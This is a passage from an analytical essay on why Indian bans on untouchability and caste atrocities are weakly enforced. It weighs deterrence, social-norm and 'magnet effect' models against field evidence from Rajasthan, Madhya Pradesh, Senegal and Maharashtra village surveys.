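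The two trials show that registration can improve quickly and cheaply, but their results for the other stages of enforcement, beginning with complaints, are less encouraging. Before the Rajasthan reforms, only 29% of crime victims had tried to report the crime. Of those who tried, 83% succeeded, so most unreported crimes were ones the victim never tried to report. Some victims thought the matter too trivial, while others expected the police to be unable or unwilling to help. Better policing should in time persuade this second group to come forward, but in Madhya Pradesh it had not done so within eleven months.

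The courts are a bigger problem. If registration in the worked example rose by the same proportion as in Rajasthan, the chance of conviction would rise from 4.4% to about 7%, provided the courts could absorb the extra cases. They probably cannot, since about 95% of Atrocities Act cases are undecided at the end of each year. When judges decide a fixed number of cases a year, new registrations lengthen the queue without producing more convictions. Higher registration would still bring some victims relief money and expose some offenders to arrest, but a government that wanted more convictions would also have to pay for judges and prosecutors.

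### A weak ban that raised child labour

On Becker's account, a ban with a small expected penalty should deter a little. It may be a waste of effort, but it should not increase the conduct it forbids. India's experience with child labour is hard to reconcile with this view.

The Child Labour (Prohibition and Regulation) Act of 1986 barred employers in listed trades from hiring children under 14. It largely exempted farming and let family businesses use their own children. An employer who broke the law faced three months to a year in prison, a fine of 10,000 to 20,000 rupees, or both. Between 2002 and 2008, inspectors made more than 3 million visits and found about 163,000 violations. About 45,500 of these led to prosecution and 8,700 to a conviction, so even an employer who was caught had only about a one-in-twenty chance of conviction.

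Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li (2015), in *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation*, compared national employment surveys from before and after the ban. Child work was falling across India in those years, but it fell by 2.6 percentage points less among children under 14, whom the ban was supposed to protect, than among older children, whom it did not cover.

The explanation is that a small risk of a fine, or of having to bribe an inspector, makes a child more expensive to employ, so the employer offers the child less. A family that sends children to work only because it cannot otherwise eat then needs more of their labour to reach the same income. Bharadwaj and colleagues did find that children's wages fell relative to adults' after the ban, and they report that the extra work came at the expense of schooling.

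Comparing younger with older children could mislead, because their employment rates might have been diverging even without the ban. The study therefore also compared children of the same age, between 10 and 13, according to whether they had a brother or sister young enough for the ban to cover. Children with such a sibling became 0.9 percentage points more likely to work, a rise of about 8% on the earlier rate. The increase was larger among poorer families and in states where inspections were more likely. However, a cross-country study by Edmonds and Shrestha found that minimum-age laws made no visible difference to whether children worked.

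A defender of strict enforcement can reply that the penalty was still far too small. In the theory behind the study, a ban that employers really feared would indeed stop them hiring children at all. But the result for inspections suggests that a government moving from weak to moderate enforcement may do harm before it reaches that point. Becker's condition describes the offender's choice but not who bears the expected penalty, which employers here passed on to the children.

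The same thing could happen wherever a ban protects people who work for those it restrains. A landowner who fears a complaint under the Atrocities Act might pay Dalit labourers less or hire someone else. It could hardly happen at a well, because drawing water doesn't involve a wage.

### Officials who share the custom

The main objection to the punishment view is that it assumes police and judges want to enforce the ban. A constable who sees nothing wrong with keeping Dalits from a well will not want to register the complaint, and a judge who agrees with him will find reasons to acquit. Where officials hold such views, extra police and courts would give more enforcement work to people who do not want to do it.

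The reply is that officials will apply a law they disagree with if neglecting it harms their careers or enforcing it diligently helps them. In a second Rajasthan experiment, Banerjee and colleagues promised officers stuck in the reserve barracks a transfer to a desirable police station if they did well at running roadside checks for drunk drivers. The promise had a very large effect on their performance, and the scheme worked within the force's existing rules.

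This answers only part of the objection, because few constables think that drunk drivers or phone thieves are within their rights. The Madhya Pradesh trial is a better test because many officers there distrusted the complainants. Registrations rose even though training and monitoring did not significantly change the share of officers who believed that women file false cases against men.

The details support the reply less well. Both male and female officers filed more civil reports, which took little effort and which no station habit discouraged. A criminal case requires an investigation and days in court, and it goes against the force's strong preference for keeping families together. Criminal cases rose only where women ran the desks, and it was female officers who became less inclined to think that complainants lie. Kruks-Wisner and colleagues found that these officers used the desks to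 build their professional standing, so they had a career interest in the work as well as some sympathy with it. The trial cannot separate the two motives, and nobody has run an equivalent trial with desks for Dalits.

Someone also has to be willing to change the incentives. Rajasthan's senior officers were able and reform-minded, but they had never proposed sending in false complainants and had ruled out anti-corruption reforms as too politically sensitive. When the trial ended, the police kept the training but dropped the visits, which had increased registration the most. In Madhya Pradesh, police leaders firmly supported the help desks at a time when violence against women was getting a great deal of public attention. Kruks-Wisner and colleagues warn that such commitments may be politically fragile.

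## The view that bans fail when they outrun custom

Louis XIII of France outlawed duelling in 1626, and he and Louis XIV even executed officers who took part, but the ban did little good. French officers fought an estimated 10,000 duels in the last thirty years of Louis XIV's reign, and more than 4,000 people died in them, according to a VoxEU article by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson. The authorities rarely saw a duel themselves, so they needed participants and witnesses to report it, and most of those people thought an officer had to fight.

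On this view, India's caste laws have the same weakness. Police depend on other people to report most violations, and neighbours do not report what they do themselves. The low chance of punishment is therefore mostly a result of custom, and hiring more police without changing custom will not raise that chance much.

### Why violators are safer in numbers

Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, turned this idea into a model. Each person has a preferred level of some conduct, θ, between 0 and 1, such as how much tax to evade. Everyone chooses a level and then meets a partner at random. A law forbids anything above a limit, L. What a person ends up with costs them

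a(B − θ)² + (1 − a)(B − Bₘ)² + harm from other people's conduct + any fine

where B is the person's own conduct after any enforcement, Bₘ is the partner's, and a is the weight the person puts on their own preference. The second term means that people want to act like their partners. A firm that hides half of a sale from the tax office, for example, has trouble dealing with a customer who wants to hide only a quarter.

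The government detects some violations on its own. When it doesn't, the violator's partner can report the violator, who then pays a fine and has to come down to the limit. In the basic model, people who obey the law always report a partner who breaks it, because reporting makes the partner more like them and reduces the harm they suffer. People who break the law never report, because investigators would look at them too.

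If the government detects 5% of violations, the chance that a violator gets caught is 0.05 + 0.95 × the share of people who obey the law. That chance is about 90% when 90% of people obey and 24% when 20% do.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how this becomes a trap. Suppose the fine is 10,000 rupees. Of every ten people, two gain nothing from the banned practice and always obey, seven gain 5,000 rupees from it, and one gains 12,000. The outcome depends on what the seven do.

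| Situation | Share obeying | Chance of being caught | Expected fine (rupees) | What the middle seven do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people obey | 90% | 90% | about 9,000 | Obey |
| Most people break the law | 20% | 24% | 2,400 | Break the law |
| Most break it, and the fine doubles | 20% | 24% | 4,800 | Break the law |
| Most break it, and police detect 40% unaided | 20% | 52% | 5,200 | Obey |
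| Most obey, but only a quarter of them dare to report | 90% | 26% | about 2,600 | Break the law |

The law, the police and the people are the same in the first two rows, yet each situation sustains itself. If a little under half the population obeyed, the expected fine would pass 5,000 rupees and the rest of the middle group would obey too. Below that point, each person who gives up the practice loses by obeying a rule that hardly anyone else keeps.

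The last row goes beyond the model, because Acemoglu and Jackson leave out retaliation against people who report. They do consider the case where people lose something by reporting, and find that nobody then reports a certain range of banned conduct. In an Indian village, that range probably includes keeping a separate cup for Dalits but not murder. A government can offset the loss by rewarding reports. The relief money under the Atrocities Act works a little like such a reward, which also gives the Act's critics a reason to suspect invented complaints.

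Caste makes bans harder to enforce. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, people break the law more when violators can easily find each other, as duellists and smugglers do. Villagers mostly eat with, marry and live beside members of their own caste, so the person who sees that a landowner keeps separate cups for Dalits is often a relative who does the same. This helps explain why neighbours don't report the practice. The model explains less well why Dalits would stay silent, since the practice harms them and they have every reason to report it.

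### Heavier fines and sudden bans

A large enough fine ends the trap. In the example, a fine of 21,000 rupees would make the middle seven obey even if nobody else in their position did. In the full model, a heavier fine that is still too small to end the trap leaves fewer violators, but those who remain behave worse.

The reason is that violators only get their way when they meet each other. If the partner obeys, the violator ends up at the legal limit and pays the same fine, however far over the limit he went. Violators therefore choose their conduct with other violators in mind:

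conduct = a × own preference + (1 − a) × average preference among violators

Suppose preferences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a is one half, and everyone with a preference above 0.6 breaks the law. The violators' average preference is 0.8, so someone who prefers 0.9 chooses 0.85. If a heavier fine makes everyone below 0.8 obey, the remaining violators' average rises to 0.9, and the same person now chooses 0.9.

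In India, many Dalits think untouchability has declined, while recorded caste murders remain above 1,000 a year. Backlash against Dalits who defy the old rules explains this violence better than the mechanism does, because the mechanism depends on a flat fine and a willing partner, and a caste murder involves neither.

Acemoglu and Jackson's result about timing matters more for lawmakers. In this version of the model, each generation deals with the one before it. If the government suddenly imposes a limit far below what people are used to, the older generation does not want to report young people who break it, because a young partner forced down to the new limit would be hard to deal with. The young expect this, so they all break the law. Some people eventually begin to obey, but society settles at the lowest level of compliance that the new law allows.

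A government can reach the same limit in small steps, with everyone obeying throughout. A person's loss from departing from custom grows with the square of the gap. If custom stands at 0.5 and the new limit is 0.2, someone who obeys at once loses about 0.3², or 0.09. With six steps of 0.05, the loss is about 0.0025 at each step, because custom moves down after every step. An expected fine of, say, 0.01 from the government's own detection is therefore too small to enforce the sudden ban but large enough to enforce each step.

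Acemoglu and Jackson prove this only for a society where people care a lot about matching their partners' behavior and the government detects little lawbreaking by itself. That is a fair description of many villages. They also assume that the government can keep to its schedule.

### Penalties that officials won't impose

In the model, the state punishes a violator once somebody reports him. The American legal scholar Dan Kahan questioned this assumption in a 2000 article, *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves*, which introduced the phrase "sticky norms". Kahan argued that when American legislators toughened the law on date rape, domestic violence and drunk driving, police became less willing to arrest, prosecutors to charge, juries to convict and judges to sentence severely. Their reluctance then made the conduct look more acceptable than before.

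In Kahan's account, officials want to do their duty but dislike punishing people more than they think is fair. If the penalty is mild, duty usually outweighs that reluctance, and most officials enforce the law. The public sees them do it, and disapproval of the conduct grows until legislators can raise the penalty without provoking resistance. If the penalty starts too high, officials hold back, the public sees that too, and disapproval weakens. Smoking is the standard example of success. Governments restricted it first in restaurants and cinemas and later in offices, and people came to expect smoke-free rooms.

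Kahan and the economists therefore disagree about heavy penalties. In the Acemoglu–Jackson model, a heavy enough fine frees a society from the trap, but Kahan would expect officials not to impose it.

Some of the Indian record supports Kahan. The minister who kept penalties low in 1976 had much the same theory, and so, apparently, did the Tamil Nadu appeal court that replaced a prison term with a small fine. But the overall conviction figures are evidence against it. In 2022, courts convicted in one of the 31 cases they decided under the mild Civil Rights Act, and in 34% of Scheduled Caste cases under the much harsher Atrocities Act. Police may have moved the strongest cases to the newer law, which would skew the comparison. Still, there is little sign that milder penalties made Indian officials more willing to convict.

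A possible explanation is that many officials doubt that a crime took place at all, rather than objecting to the size of the penalty, so a lighter sentence does not address their doubt.

### Prejudice as a demand for evidence

The best account of how this doubt works is Fuchs's *Rethinking the Atrocities Act* (2022). Fuchs, an anthropologist, spent eighteen months in three districts of Rajasthan between 2016 and 2018 and followed forty atrocity cases from the villages to the courts. Most of the victims were Meghwals, a Dalit caste. A senior police officer in Jaipur, from the high-ranking Rajput caste, told Fuchs that he ignored most complaints under the Act unless the media took an interest or there had been a massacre. Most of the police officers, court clerks and district judges Fuchs spoke to believed that the law attracted false complaints.

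Few of them needed to express contempt for Dalits to stop a case. They could ask for evidence that the complainant did not have.

Choti Lal Meghwal, a labourer, wanted to add a balcony to his new concrete house. The Rajput council in his village forbade it, and when he refused to obey, it announced that Meghwals working in Rajput fields could now relieve themselves only on their own land. That land was miles away, and some Meghwals had none, so everyone understood that the council was banning them from work. Medical and transport services soon cut them off too. Imposing a social boycott is an offence under the Atrocities Act, but the police interviewed almost nobody except the council and closed the case on the ground that no Rajput had used the words "social boycott", which was true. Choti Lal thought afterwards that he had lacked the right words.

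Judges did something similar with motive. One, a Brahmin, had disposed of a case in which two men from the Jat caste raped a Meghwal girl. He told Fuchs that nothing proved they had raped her because of her caste. Yet for offences since January 2016, the Act's clause on serious crimes has required only that the accused knew the victim's caste, and courts must presume that an accused who knew the victim or her family had this knowledge. Fuchs found that judges typically did not apply the presumption. They described their stricter standard as ordinary criminal procedure.

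This evidence fits the explanation based on custom well, and it shows why training officials in the text of the law may achieve little. An officer can follow the procedure, write a report in which every sentence is accurate, and still protect the practice the law bans.

Another of Fuchs's cases does not fit this view well. Phula Ram Meghwal, a farm worker, died on his Jat employer's land after a dispute over wages. His son Rajendre said the body had marks of torture. The police first refused to use the Atrocities Act, then registered the wrong offence under it, and finally closed the case as a natural death while the autopsy report was still pending. A friend had heard screams from the field that night but would not testify, because he expected the employer, a rich man with a relative in the state legislature, to kill him if he did. He stayed silent out of fear, not because custom had persuaded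 him that the death was normal, and a change in what the village approved of would not have made him much safer.

Of the forty cases, 32 ended in out-of-court settlements. Dalit activists saw these settlements as defeats that taught the higher castes to ignore the law, but many of the families disagreed. One man used the settlement money to pay off his debts to a Jat family, build a house and send his daughters to college. He thought the Jats would now leave him alone because he had shown that he had powerful friends. The Act can therefore change how people in a village behave without a conviction, an effect that conviction rates don't measure.

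### The dispute over false complaints

In March 2018 the Supreme Court of India took up the officials' suspicion. A state employee had complained of caste bias in his performance reports and later brought a case against the official who refused permission to prosecute the employee's superiors. The Court threw out that case and changed the procedure for everyone accused under the Act. It restricted the arrest of public servants, required a senior police officer's approval to arrest anyone else, let police hold an enquiry before registering a complaint, and allowed anticipatory bail where a complaint looked baseless. Fuchs notes that the judges also warned that the Act might promote casteism instead of ending it.

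Dalit organisations called a national strike for 2 April, and at least nine people died in the violence that day. Parliament reversed the ruling in August by removing the enquiry and the approvals and restating the bar on anticipatory bail. Upper-caste groups then held their own strike against the amendment. In October 2019 the Court withdrew its main directions, and in February 2020 it upheld the amendment but said judges could still grant anticipatory bail if a complaint did not disclose an offence on its face.

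In 2018 the judges relied on two official figures to estimate how common false complaints were. Police had classified 5,347 cases involving Scheduled Castes as false in 2016, equal to about 13% of the number registered that year. Courts had decided 15,638 cases in 2015, and about 70% of them ended in acquittal or discharge.

Neither figure is strong evidence that complaints are false. Police records count both Choti Lal's complaint and the one about Phula Ram's death as false. Acquittals often result from hostile witnesses and poor investigation, and by November 2018 the central government itself was telling the Court that police and prosecutors were to blame for them. Officials who expect lies close cases as false, judges cite the closures, and the next officer has more reason to expect a lie. This feedback loop is much like the one in the Acemoglu–Jackson model.

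The evidence that false cases are rare also has problems. Fuchs says the research data conflicted with the myth of the false case, and a Dalit lawyer in Jaipur argued that it is hard to invent an accusation in a village where everyone knows your movements. But Fuchs always worked with Dalit activists or community members and set out to follow survivors, and a person who had made up a complaint would have been unlikely to volunteer. The settlements also show that a registered case can be worth a lot of money or political support. In one case, leaders of a Meghwal association persuaded a girl's father to settle her rape complaint partly in return for Jat votes in the next state election. The rape was real, but someone could use an invented complaint as leverage in the same way.

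False complaints exist, as they do for any crime, but someone would have to reinvestigate a random sample of closed cases to estimate how many. Meanwhile, the 2018 rules put the burden of that uncertainty on complainants, at the stage of enforcement where they were already weakest.

### The campus rules of 2026

The same argument returned in January 2026, this time about universities. In 2012 the University Grants Commission, which regulates Indian higher education, had issued rules on caste discrimination that encouraged universities to set up complaint procedures. Outlook India's *UGC Regulations* describes those rules as largely advisory, with no real penalties. In 2019 the mothers of Rohith Vemula and Payal Tadvi, two students who had killed themselves after alleging caste discrimination, asked India's Supreme Court for stronger rules. In September 2025 the court told the commission to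 issue new rules as early as possible.

After criticism, the commission dropped its draft's fine for false complaints and extended protection to the Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged castes that ranked above the untouchables, according to The News Minute's *UGC can debar universities for caste bias under newly notified regulations*. The final rules, issued on 13 January, required every institution to have an equity committee and a 24-hour helpline. Institutions that failed to comply could lose access to funding schemes or the power to grant degrees, according to SCC Online's *UGC 2026 Row* (2026).

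The new rules lasted sixteen days. Upper-caste students protested that the definition of caste-based discrimination excluded them and that nothing protected them from malicious accusations. On 29 January the Supreme Court suspended the rules as vague and open to misuse, warning that they might divide society, according to Careers360's *Centre to SC* (2026). The 2012 rules came back into force. Supreme Court Observer's *Regulatory hurdles* notes that the judges raised objections the petitioners had not pressed, and that the government's lawyer, normally a forceful advocate, said very little.

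The government never mounted much of a defence of the rules. In August it told the Court that it was reconsidering them. In November it was considering a committee to revisit them (Roy, *Mooting committee to revisit UGC Regulations on caste discrimination*). On 7 December it announced that the commission had appointed one, and the judges asked for a report within eight weeks (Roy, *Panel set up to revisit UGC 2026 equity regulations on caste discrimination*).

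Kahan would call this a hard shove that met resistance, since the advisory rules lasted fourteen years and the enforceable ones collapsed in about two weeks. But there is little sign that the advisory rules changed custom on campus in those fourteen years. They lacked the official enforcement that makes Kahan's nudges work.

The 2026 rules were also probably less strict than their opponents feared. Two writers in The Wire complained that the head of each institution would chair the committee that both investigated and judged complaints, and that the new rules had dropped a list of 28 specific forms of discrimination. University heads might well have met the formal requirements and changed little.

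The demand for equal treatment of all students raises the separate question of whether a rule against discrimination must protect every group in the same way. Law and Other Things' *Must Equality Be Symmetrical?* argues that the constitution often treats inequality as running in one direction, for instance in its ban on untouchability. The Atrocities Act does the same, since only people outside the protected groups can commit its main offences. A symmetrical rule would probably have provoked less protest, but it would also have let dominant groups file complaints against the students it was meant to protect.

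### Female genital cutting in Senegal

Senegal offers a more direct test of what happens when a criminal ban conflicts with a strong custom. In 1999 it made female genital cutting punishable by six months to five years in prison, the same range the Atrocities Act sets for its main offences. Only some communities were already debating whether to give up the practice.

In the 2013 article *Legislating Change?*, the anthropologist Bettina Shell-Duncan and three co-authors studied how rural communities responded to the law. The law helped where people were already questioning the practice and local reform efforts were under way. Fear of prosecution gave families who were considering stopping another reason to stop, and it strengthened the position of those who already had. Where the custom was firm and nobody local was campaigning against it, some people reacted against the law and continued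 in secret.

This is roughly what we would expect from the table above. The same ban can push a community past the tipping point if it is already close, but have little effect if it is far away. However, the communities were not randomly chosen, and those with active reform programmes may have been about to change anyway.

The two customs also differ in who benefits. Families in Senegal often had their daughters cut because they feared nobody would marry the girls otherwise. If everyone stopped together, that fear would disappear and parents would lose nothing. People who keep Dalits away from the well gain labour and status, and they would lose both even if the whole village changed at once. Public discussion can help families abandon a practice that many follow reluctantly, but it is much less likely to change the behaviour of landowners who are content with the existing arrangement.

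### Who waits while custom changes

Gradualism makes the victims keep suffering so that the transition can be smooth. A Dalit woman who needs water today is not helped by a plan to open the well when her neighbours are ready. Martin Luther King made this complaint in his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail, where he wrote that for black Americans "wait" had almost always meant "never".

Gradualism also lets opponents set the pace. If lawmakers tighten a rule only as fast as custom allows, people who want to keep the practice have a reason to hold out. Likewise, a company that wants to delay an AI rule has a reason to say it isn't ready. The Acemoglu–Jackson model leaves this out because its government fixes the series of laws in advance and nobody can lobby between steps. In real politics, people fight over each step, as the campus rules showed.

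Defenders of gradualism can reply that victims also wait for protection under a sudden ban. India banned untouchability in every form in 1950, and Dalits were still waiting for enforcement decades later. They could argue that a narrow rule the police enforced would have done more for a Dalit woman barred from a well than a broad rule they ignored.

The reply is sound within its limits, but India offers little evidence that officials would have enforced the narrow rule. India raised the penalties in 1976 and again in 1989, but it never followed Acemoglu and Jackson's recommendation to widen the ban step by step, which would have meant opening the wells first and moving on to temples and tea shops once people complied. Their method depends on success at every step, whereas India passed each new law after the last one had failed. A government that tried their method would also have had to tell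 Dalits that some forms of untouchability were legal for now.

Milder laws might not have avoided a backlash either. Resistance in India has often followed gains by Dalits that were unrelated to criminal penalties. For example, violence followed political quotas.

Acemoglu and Jackson show that tolerating some law-breaking can leave society better off than full compliance, but only if the harm to others is small. Their calculation also counts the satisfaction of the people who break the law. Patience may be reasonable for a minor breach of a product standard, but the harm of untouchability is far too large, and few people would want to count a landowner's pleasure in his rank as a benefit.

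Their main example of a law that changed custom quickly is the American civil rights legislation of the 1960s, which shocked much of the South. Acemoglu and Jackson (2014), an earlier version of *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, attributes such successes to laws designed to work with existing norms and backed by enough resources to change them. The South's norms were plainly hostile to the legislation, so much of its success must have come from the resources. In the worked example, too, a police force that detects 40% of violations unaided can make the middle group obey without waiting for custom to change.

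## The view that a ban can change custom even when seldom enforced

A 1962 survey of 25 villages in two districts of Maharashtra, in western India, found that Dalits could not draw water from the common source in 80% of them. In 2000, a survey of other villages in the state found the same in 33%. Indian courts convicted very few people of untouchability offences in those decades, so fear of prison is very unlikely to explain such a large drop. The drop is also hard to reconcile with the view that bans fail when they are too far ahead of custom, because the 1955 Act was far ahead of village custom and custom still moved towards it.

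The third explanation is that the law itself may have changed custom. A ban could do this with few convictions in at least three ways. People may learn from it that others disapprove of the practice (the expressive effect). They may use it to settle who gives way to whom (the coordinating effect). The weaker side may also get better terms within the village because it can now go to court (the magnet effect).

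### Disapproval and coordination

The expressive effect depends on people wanting others to think well of them. McAdams and Rasmusen (2005), in *Norms in Law and Economics*, argue that a new norm can arise among such people when most of them approve or disapprove of some conduct, others have a chance of noticing who engages in it, and nearly everyone knows both of these things. People often lack this knowledge. Suppose six in ten families in a village privately dislike keeping a separate cup for Dalits, but all keep one because each believes that almost everyone else wants the practice to continue. If Parliament then bans it and the ban is widely publicized, the families who dislike the practice have some evidence that their opinion is common, and a few may throw the cup away. McAdams, in *The Expressive Powers of Law*, applies the same reasoning to smoking bans, from which people learn about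 the risk of smoking and how many others object to it.

This can work only where the disapproval already exists and people have heard of the law. Many of the Dalits in the National Law School's survey had not heard of it. Even a villager who knows the Act may reasonably think that a vote in Delhi is weak evidence of what the neighbours think.

The coordinating effect can occur without anyone's disapproval. In University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, McAdams gives the example of a one-way traffic sign, which drivers might well obey even without fines. Nobody wants a head-on crash, and the sign gives each driver a reason to expect the others to go the same way. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, by McAdams and the psychologist Janice Nadler, calls this the focal point theory.

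The theory also covers people whose interests partly conflict. *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) reports an earlier experiment in which pairs of people played a game. Each player did best by insisting while the other gave way, and both did badly if both insisted. A message pointing to one of the two outcomes in which only one player insisted made that outcome more likely, even when the players could see that a random device had chosen the message.

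A village tap can present the same problem. A Dalit and a landowner's son arrive at almost the same time, each wants to go first, and a fight would be bad for both. Under caste custom the Dalit waits, and because both expect this, they don't fight. A law that opened the tap to all could support a different rule, such as first come, first served, which would prevent a fight equally well if both expected it.

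However, the two of them already know what to expect, and the landowner's son has little reason to fear a fight if his relatives are within earshot. The ban should therefore do most to coordinate behaviour where no custom exists yet, for instance on a new bus route or at a polling station.

### A wage dispute before the village council

The magnet effect comes from a model of village justice in *Modern Law as a Magnet to Reform Unfair Customs* (Aldashev, Chaara and colleagues, 2009). In the model, a member of the local elite has a dispute with a "commoner". A customary authority that favours the elite gives its verdict first. Either side can then go to a state court, but whoever does loses their place in village life. Aldashev and colleagues note that the model can describe Indian caste if the custom represents the interests of the highest castes.

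An example with invented figures shows how it works. A landowner owes a Dalit labourer 10,000 rupees in wages. The village council would like to award him only 1,000. In court he would have a 60% chance of getting the full sum, but he would spend 1,000 rupees on fares and lost working days. His neighbours would also cut him off from credit, jobs and help, a loss he puts at 2,000 rupees. If he is indifferent to risk,

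value of going to court = 0.6 × 10,000 − 1,000 − 2,000 = 3,000 rupees

He will therefore refuse any award below 3,000. The council loses standing when a villager takes a dispute to court, so it would award up to 4,000 to prevent this. It awards 3,000 and he accepts. The law has tripled what he gets, although the dispute never reaches a court and so does not appear in the court's records.

| Situation | Expected court award (rupees) | Cost of going | Value of going | What happens |
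|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 3,000 | below zero | Council awards 1,000 |
| Law, 60% chance of winning | 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | Council awards 3,000 |
| Same law, 10% chance of winning | 1,000 | 3,000 | below zero | Council awards 1,000 |
| 60% chance, and he can find work in town, so exclusion costs him only 1,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Council awards 4,000 |
| 60% chance, and the law adds 5,000 in damages | 9,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | Council stays at 1,000 and he goes to court |

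In the last row the labourer does well, but the custom does not change, because the council would lose too much by matching the court and stops trying. Aldashev and colleagues also worked out a version in which some commoners could live outside the village more easily than others. In that version, a stronger law always improves the custom somewhat, and the people with the best prospects elsewhere go to court. Even so, *Using the law to change the custom* (Aldashev, Chaara and colleagues, 2012) showed that a moderate reform sometimes does more for the disadvantaged as a whole than a radical one.

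The third row matters most for India. A law may produce few court cases because it works so well that nobody needs to use it, or because nobody expects anything from it. With these figures, the council raises its award only if the labourer has more than a 40% chance of winning. A law can therefore work through the magnet effect with very few cases, but only if the cases people bring have a good chance of success.

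The Indian statutes would probably need more than the threat of conviction to have this effect. A landowner accused under the Atrocities Act also risks arrest without anticipatory bail, and the victim may receive relief money before any verdict. These provisions seem to help victims bargain, since most of the cases that Fuchs followed ended in settlements, some on terms the families liked. But those families had already complained to the police, whereas in the model the mere possibility of a complaint is enough.

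Aldashev and colleagues give several real cases. In 2004 Morocco let women start a divorce without proving ill-treatment. Four years later, in the Berber village of Tassali, most heads of household no longer forced their daughters to marry a man the parents had chosen, and they treated their wives more gently for fear of divorce. In Jharkhand, in eastern India, a 1949 law departed only a little from existing practice by recognising a limited form of inheritance through a resident son-in-law. Village elders afterwards became more willing to let women inherit land.

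A case from Mali shows that people with little to lose from social exclusion may go to court instead. A village association fined a Fulani herder for cutting a tree, and he took the matter to a judge and won. The Fulani came to the village only for part of the year, so exclusion from its social life would have mattered little to him.

These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. The Moroccan evidence comes from one author's fieldwork in one village, and there is no similar village without the new law to compare it with.

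An unenforced law may also change what the weaker side feels entitled to. Depoorter and Tontrup studied a smoking ban that nobody enforced and concluded that people come to regard a right the law gives them as their own, and then resent violations even when they suffer no harm. A Dalit woman who knows she has a legal right to use the well may object to exclusion that her mother put up with, which could improve her position or provoke violence.

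### Judgements that jump at a legal limit

The best evidence that a law affects how people judge conduct comes from *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023), which reports experiments with about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China. Laws and norms usually develop together, so it is hard to tell which causes which. Lane and colleagues avoided this problem by studying laws with a numerical limit. Someone driving at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than someone driving at 69, so if people judge the two very differently when the limit is 70, the law is probably the reason.

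Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), an earlier version of the paper, describes the British and Chinese experiments in detail. Participants read short stories about a person whose conduct fell just inside or just outside a legal limit, and each participant saw only one version of each story. They rated how socially appropriate the conduct was, on a scale coded from −1 to +1. Most could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so they had a reason to report the general opinion instead of their own. The table shows how much the average rating fell in the British samples when the conduct crossed the limit.

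| Legal limit | Just legal | Just illegal | Fall in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of consent | 16 years 1 month | 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Age for buying alcohol | 18 years 1 month | 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Cash carried into the country undeclared | €9,900 | €10,100 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Alcohol in a driver's blood | 0.079% | 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Motorway speed | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

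The driving laws had the weakest effect among British students. The jump for speeding was not statistically significant, and the jump for drink-driving was only marginally so. Among 248 students in China, the jumps were largest for undeclared cash and speeding, smaller for the two age limits, and not significant for drink-driving.

Any number in the story might have produced a jump, so the researchers added invented limits, such as a petition to let motorists drive at 75. These produced no significant jump in seven of ten tests. In one test, on drink-driving, the invented limit mattered about as much as the real one, which makes the result for that law even weaker.

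Lane and colleagues explain the pattern by what people can infer about someone from an offence. Someone who knowingly sells alcohol to a boy a month too young has accepted the risk of punishment, and participants rated such a person as less honest and less trustworthy. People can infer less from speeding, because a driver can do it by accident. A company might similarly give up a restricted use of AI because customers would think worse of it for knowingly breaking the law. This may be one reason some New York employers dropped hiring tools before the city had penalised anyone.

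The experiments measured judgements, not conduct. Their explanation also requires some enforcement, because in the model the jump disappears as the chance of being caught falls to zero. Lane and colleagues found jumps in China, where the rule of law is weaker than in Britain, but neither country is much like a village where almost no one is convicted for turning someone away from a well.

### Wells and temples in Maharashtra

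The longest record of how untouchability itself changed comes from Maharashtra. In a public lecture, *Why Untouchability, Caste Discrimination and Atrocities still persists despite Law?*, the economist Thorat (2017) brought together village surveys made between 1958 and 2015. The first, made three years after the 1955 Act, found that the Mahars, a large Dalit caste, still had to use separate water sources and could not enter the temples. The four surveys in the table covered both water and temples.

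| Year | Villages surveyed | Dalits barred from common water | Dalits barred from temples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 25, in Nasik and Buldhana | 80% | 65% |
| 1970 | 206, in eight districts | about 77% (wells) | about 70% |
| 1991 | 95, mostly in the Marathwada region | about 45% (no shared source) | about 81% |
| 2000 | 51, across the state's regions | 33% | about 50% |

Different organisations surveyed different villages and asked different questions. The high temple figure for 1991 probably reflects the region surveyed more than any real increase. Nobody resurveyed the 1962 villages, so the 47-point fall for water is a rough guide at best. Still, a decline that appears in every survey is unlikely to be due to sampling alone.

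Most of the fall came after 1970, when the ban was already fifteen years old. If the 1955 Act had worked by showing people that others disapproved, wells should have opened sooner. The delay fits the magnet effect better, because that effect depends on victims being able to live without the village's goodwill, and they may have gained that independence only gradually.

Official cases were rare even at the end of the period. From 1995 to 2015 the state registered an average of 1,060 crimes a year against Scheduled Castes, about one for every forty villages, and most of these involved violence and abuse.

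Thorat describes three outcomes now. In places such as post offices, buses, police stations and polling booths, Dalits have open access and people treat them much like anyone else. Elsewhere Dalits have access but get worse treatment, as when a health worker avoids entering their homes or a village council seats its Dalit members on the floor. The third outcome is complete denial, which persists in some villages at temples and wells and on roads Dalits want to use for processions.

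The middle outcome makes progress hard to measure. In 1991 Dalits and upper castes shared a water source in 52 of the 95 villages, but the upper castes there poured the water into Dalits' pots from a height to avoid contact. A survey that recorded only whether Dalits could get water would count these villages as successes.

Open access is most common where the state runs the service and where little custom existed before it. The coordinating effect should be strongest there, although a government can also open these services by instructing its own staff. Such instruction has limits, since postmen in 10% of the villages surveyed in 2000 still treated Dalits differently when delivering letters. Self-interest also plays a part, as when upper-caste villagers walked Dalits to the polling booth to secure their votes.

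Private life has changed least. In 2000 upper-caste families in 51% of the villages kept Dalits out of their homes or stopped them at the threshold or courtyard. In the national India Human Development Survey of 2011–12, interviewers asked households whether any member practised untouchability, and asked those who said no whether a Dalit could enter their kitchen or use their utensils. About 27% admitted to the practice in one answer or the other. The true share is probably higher, because some people will not admit it to an interviewer.

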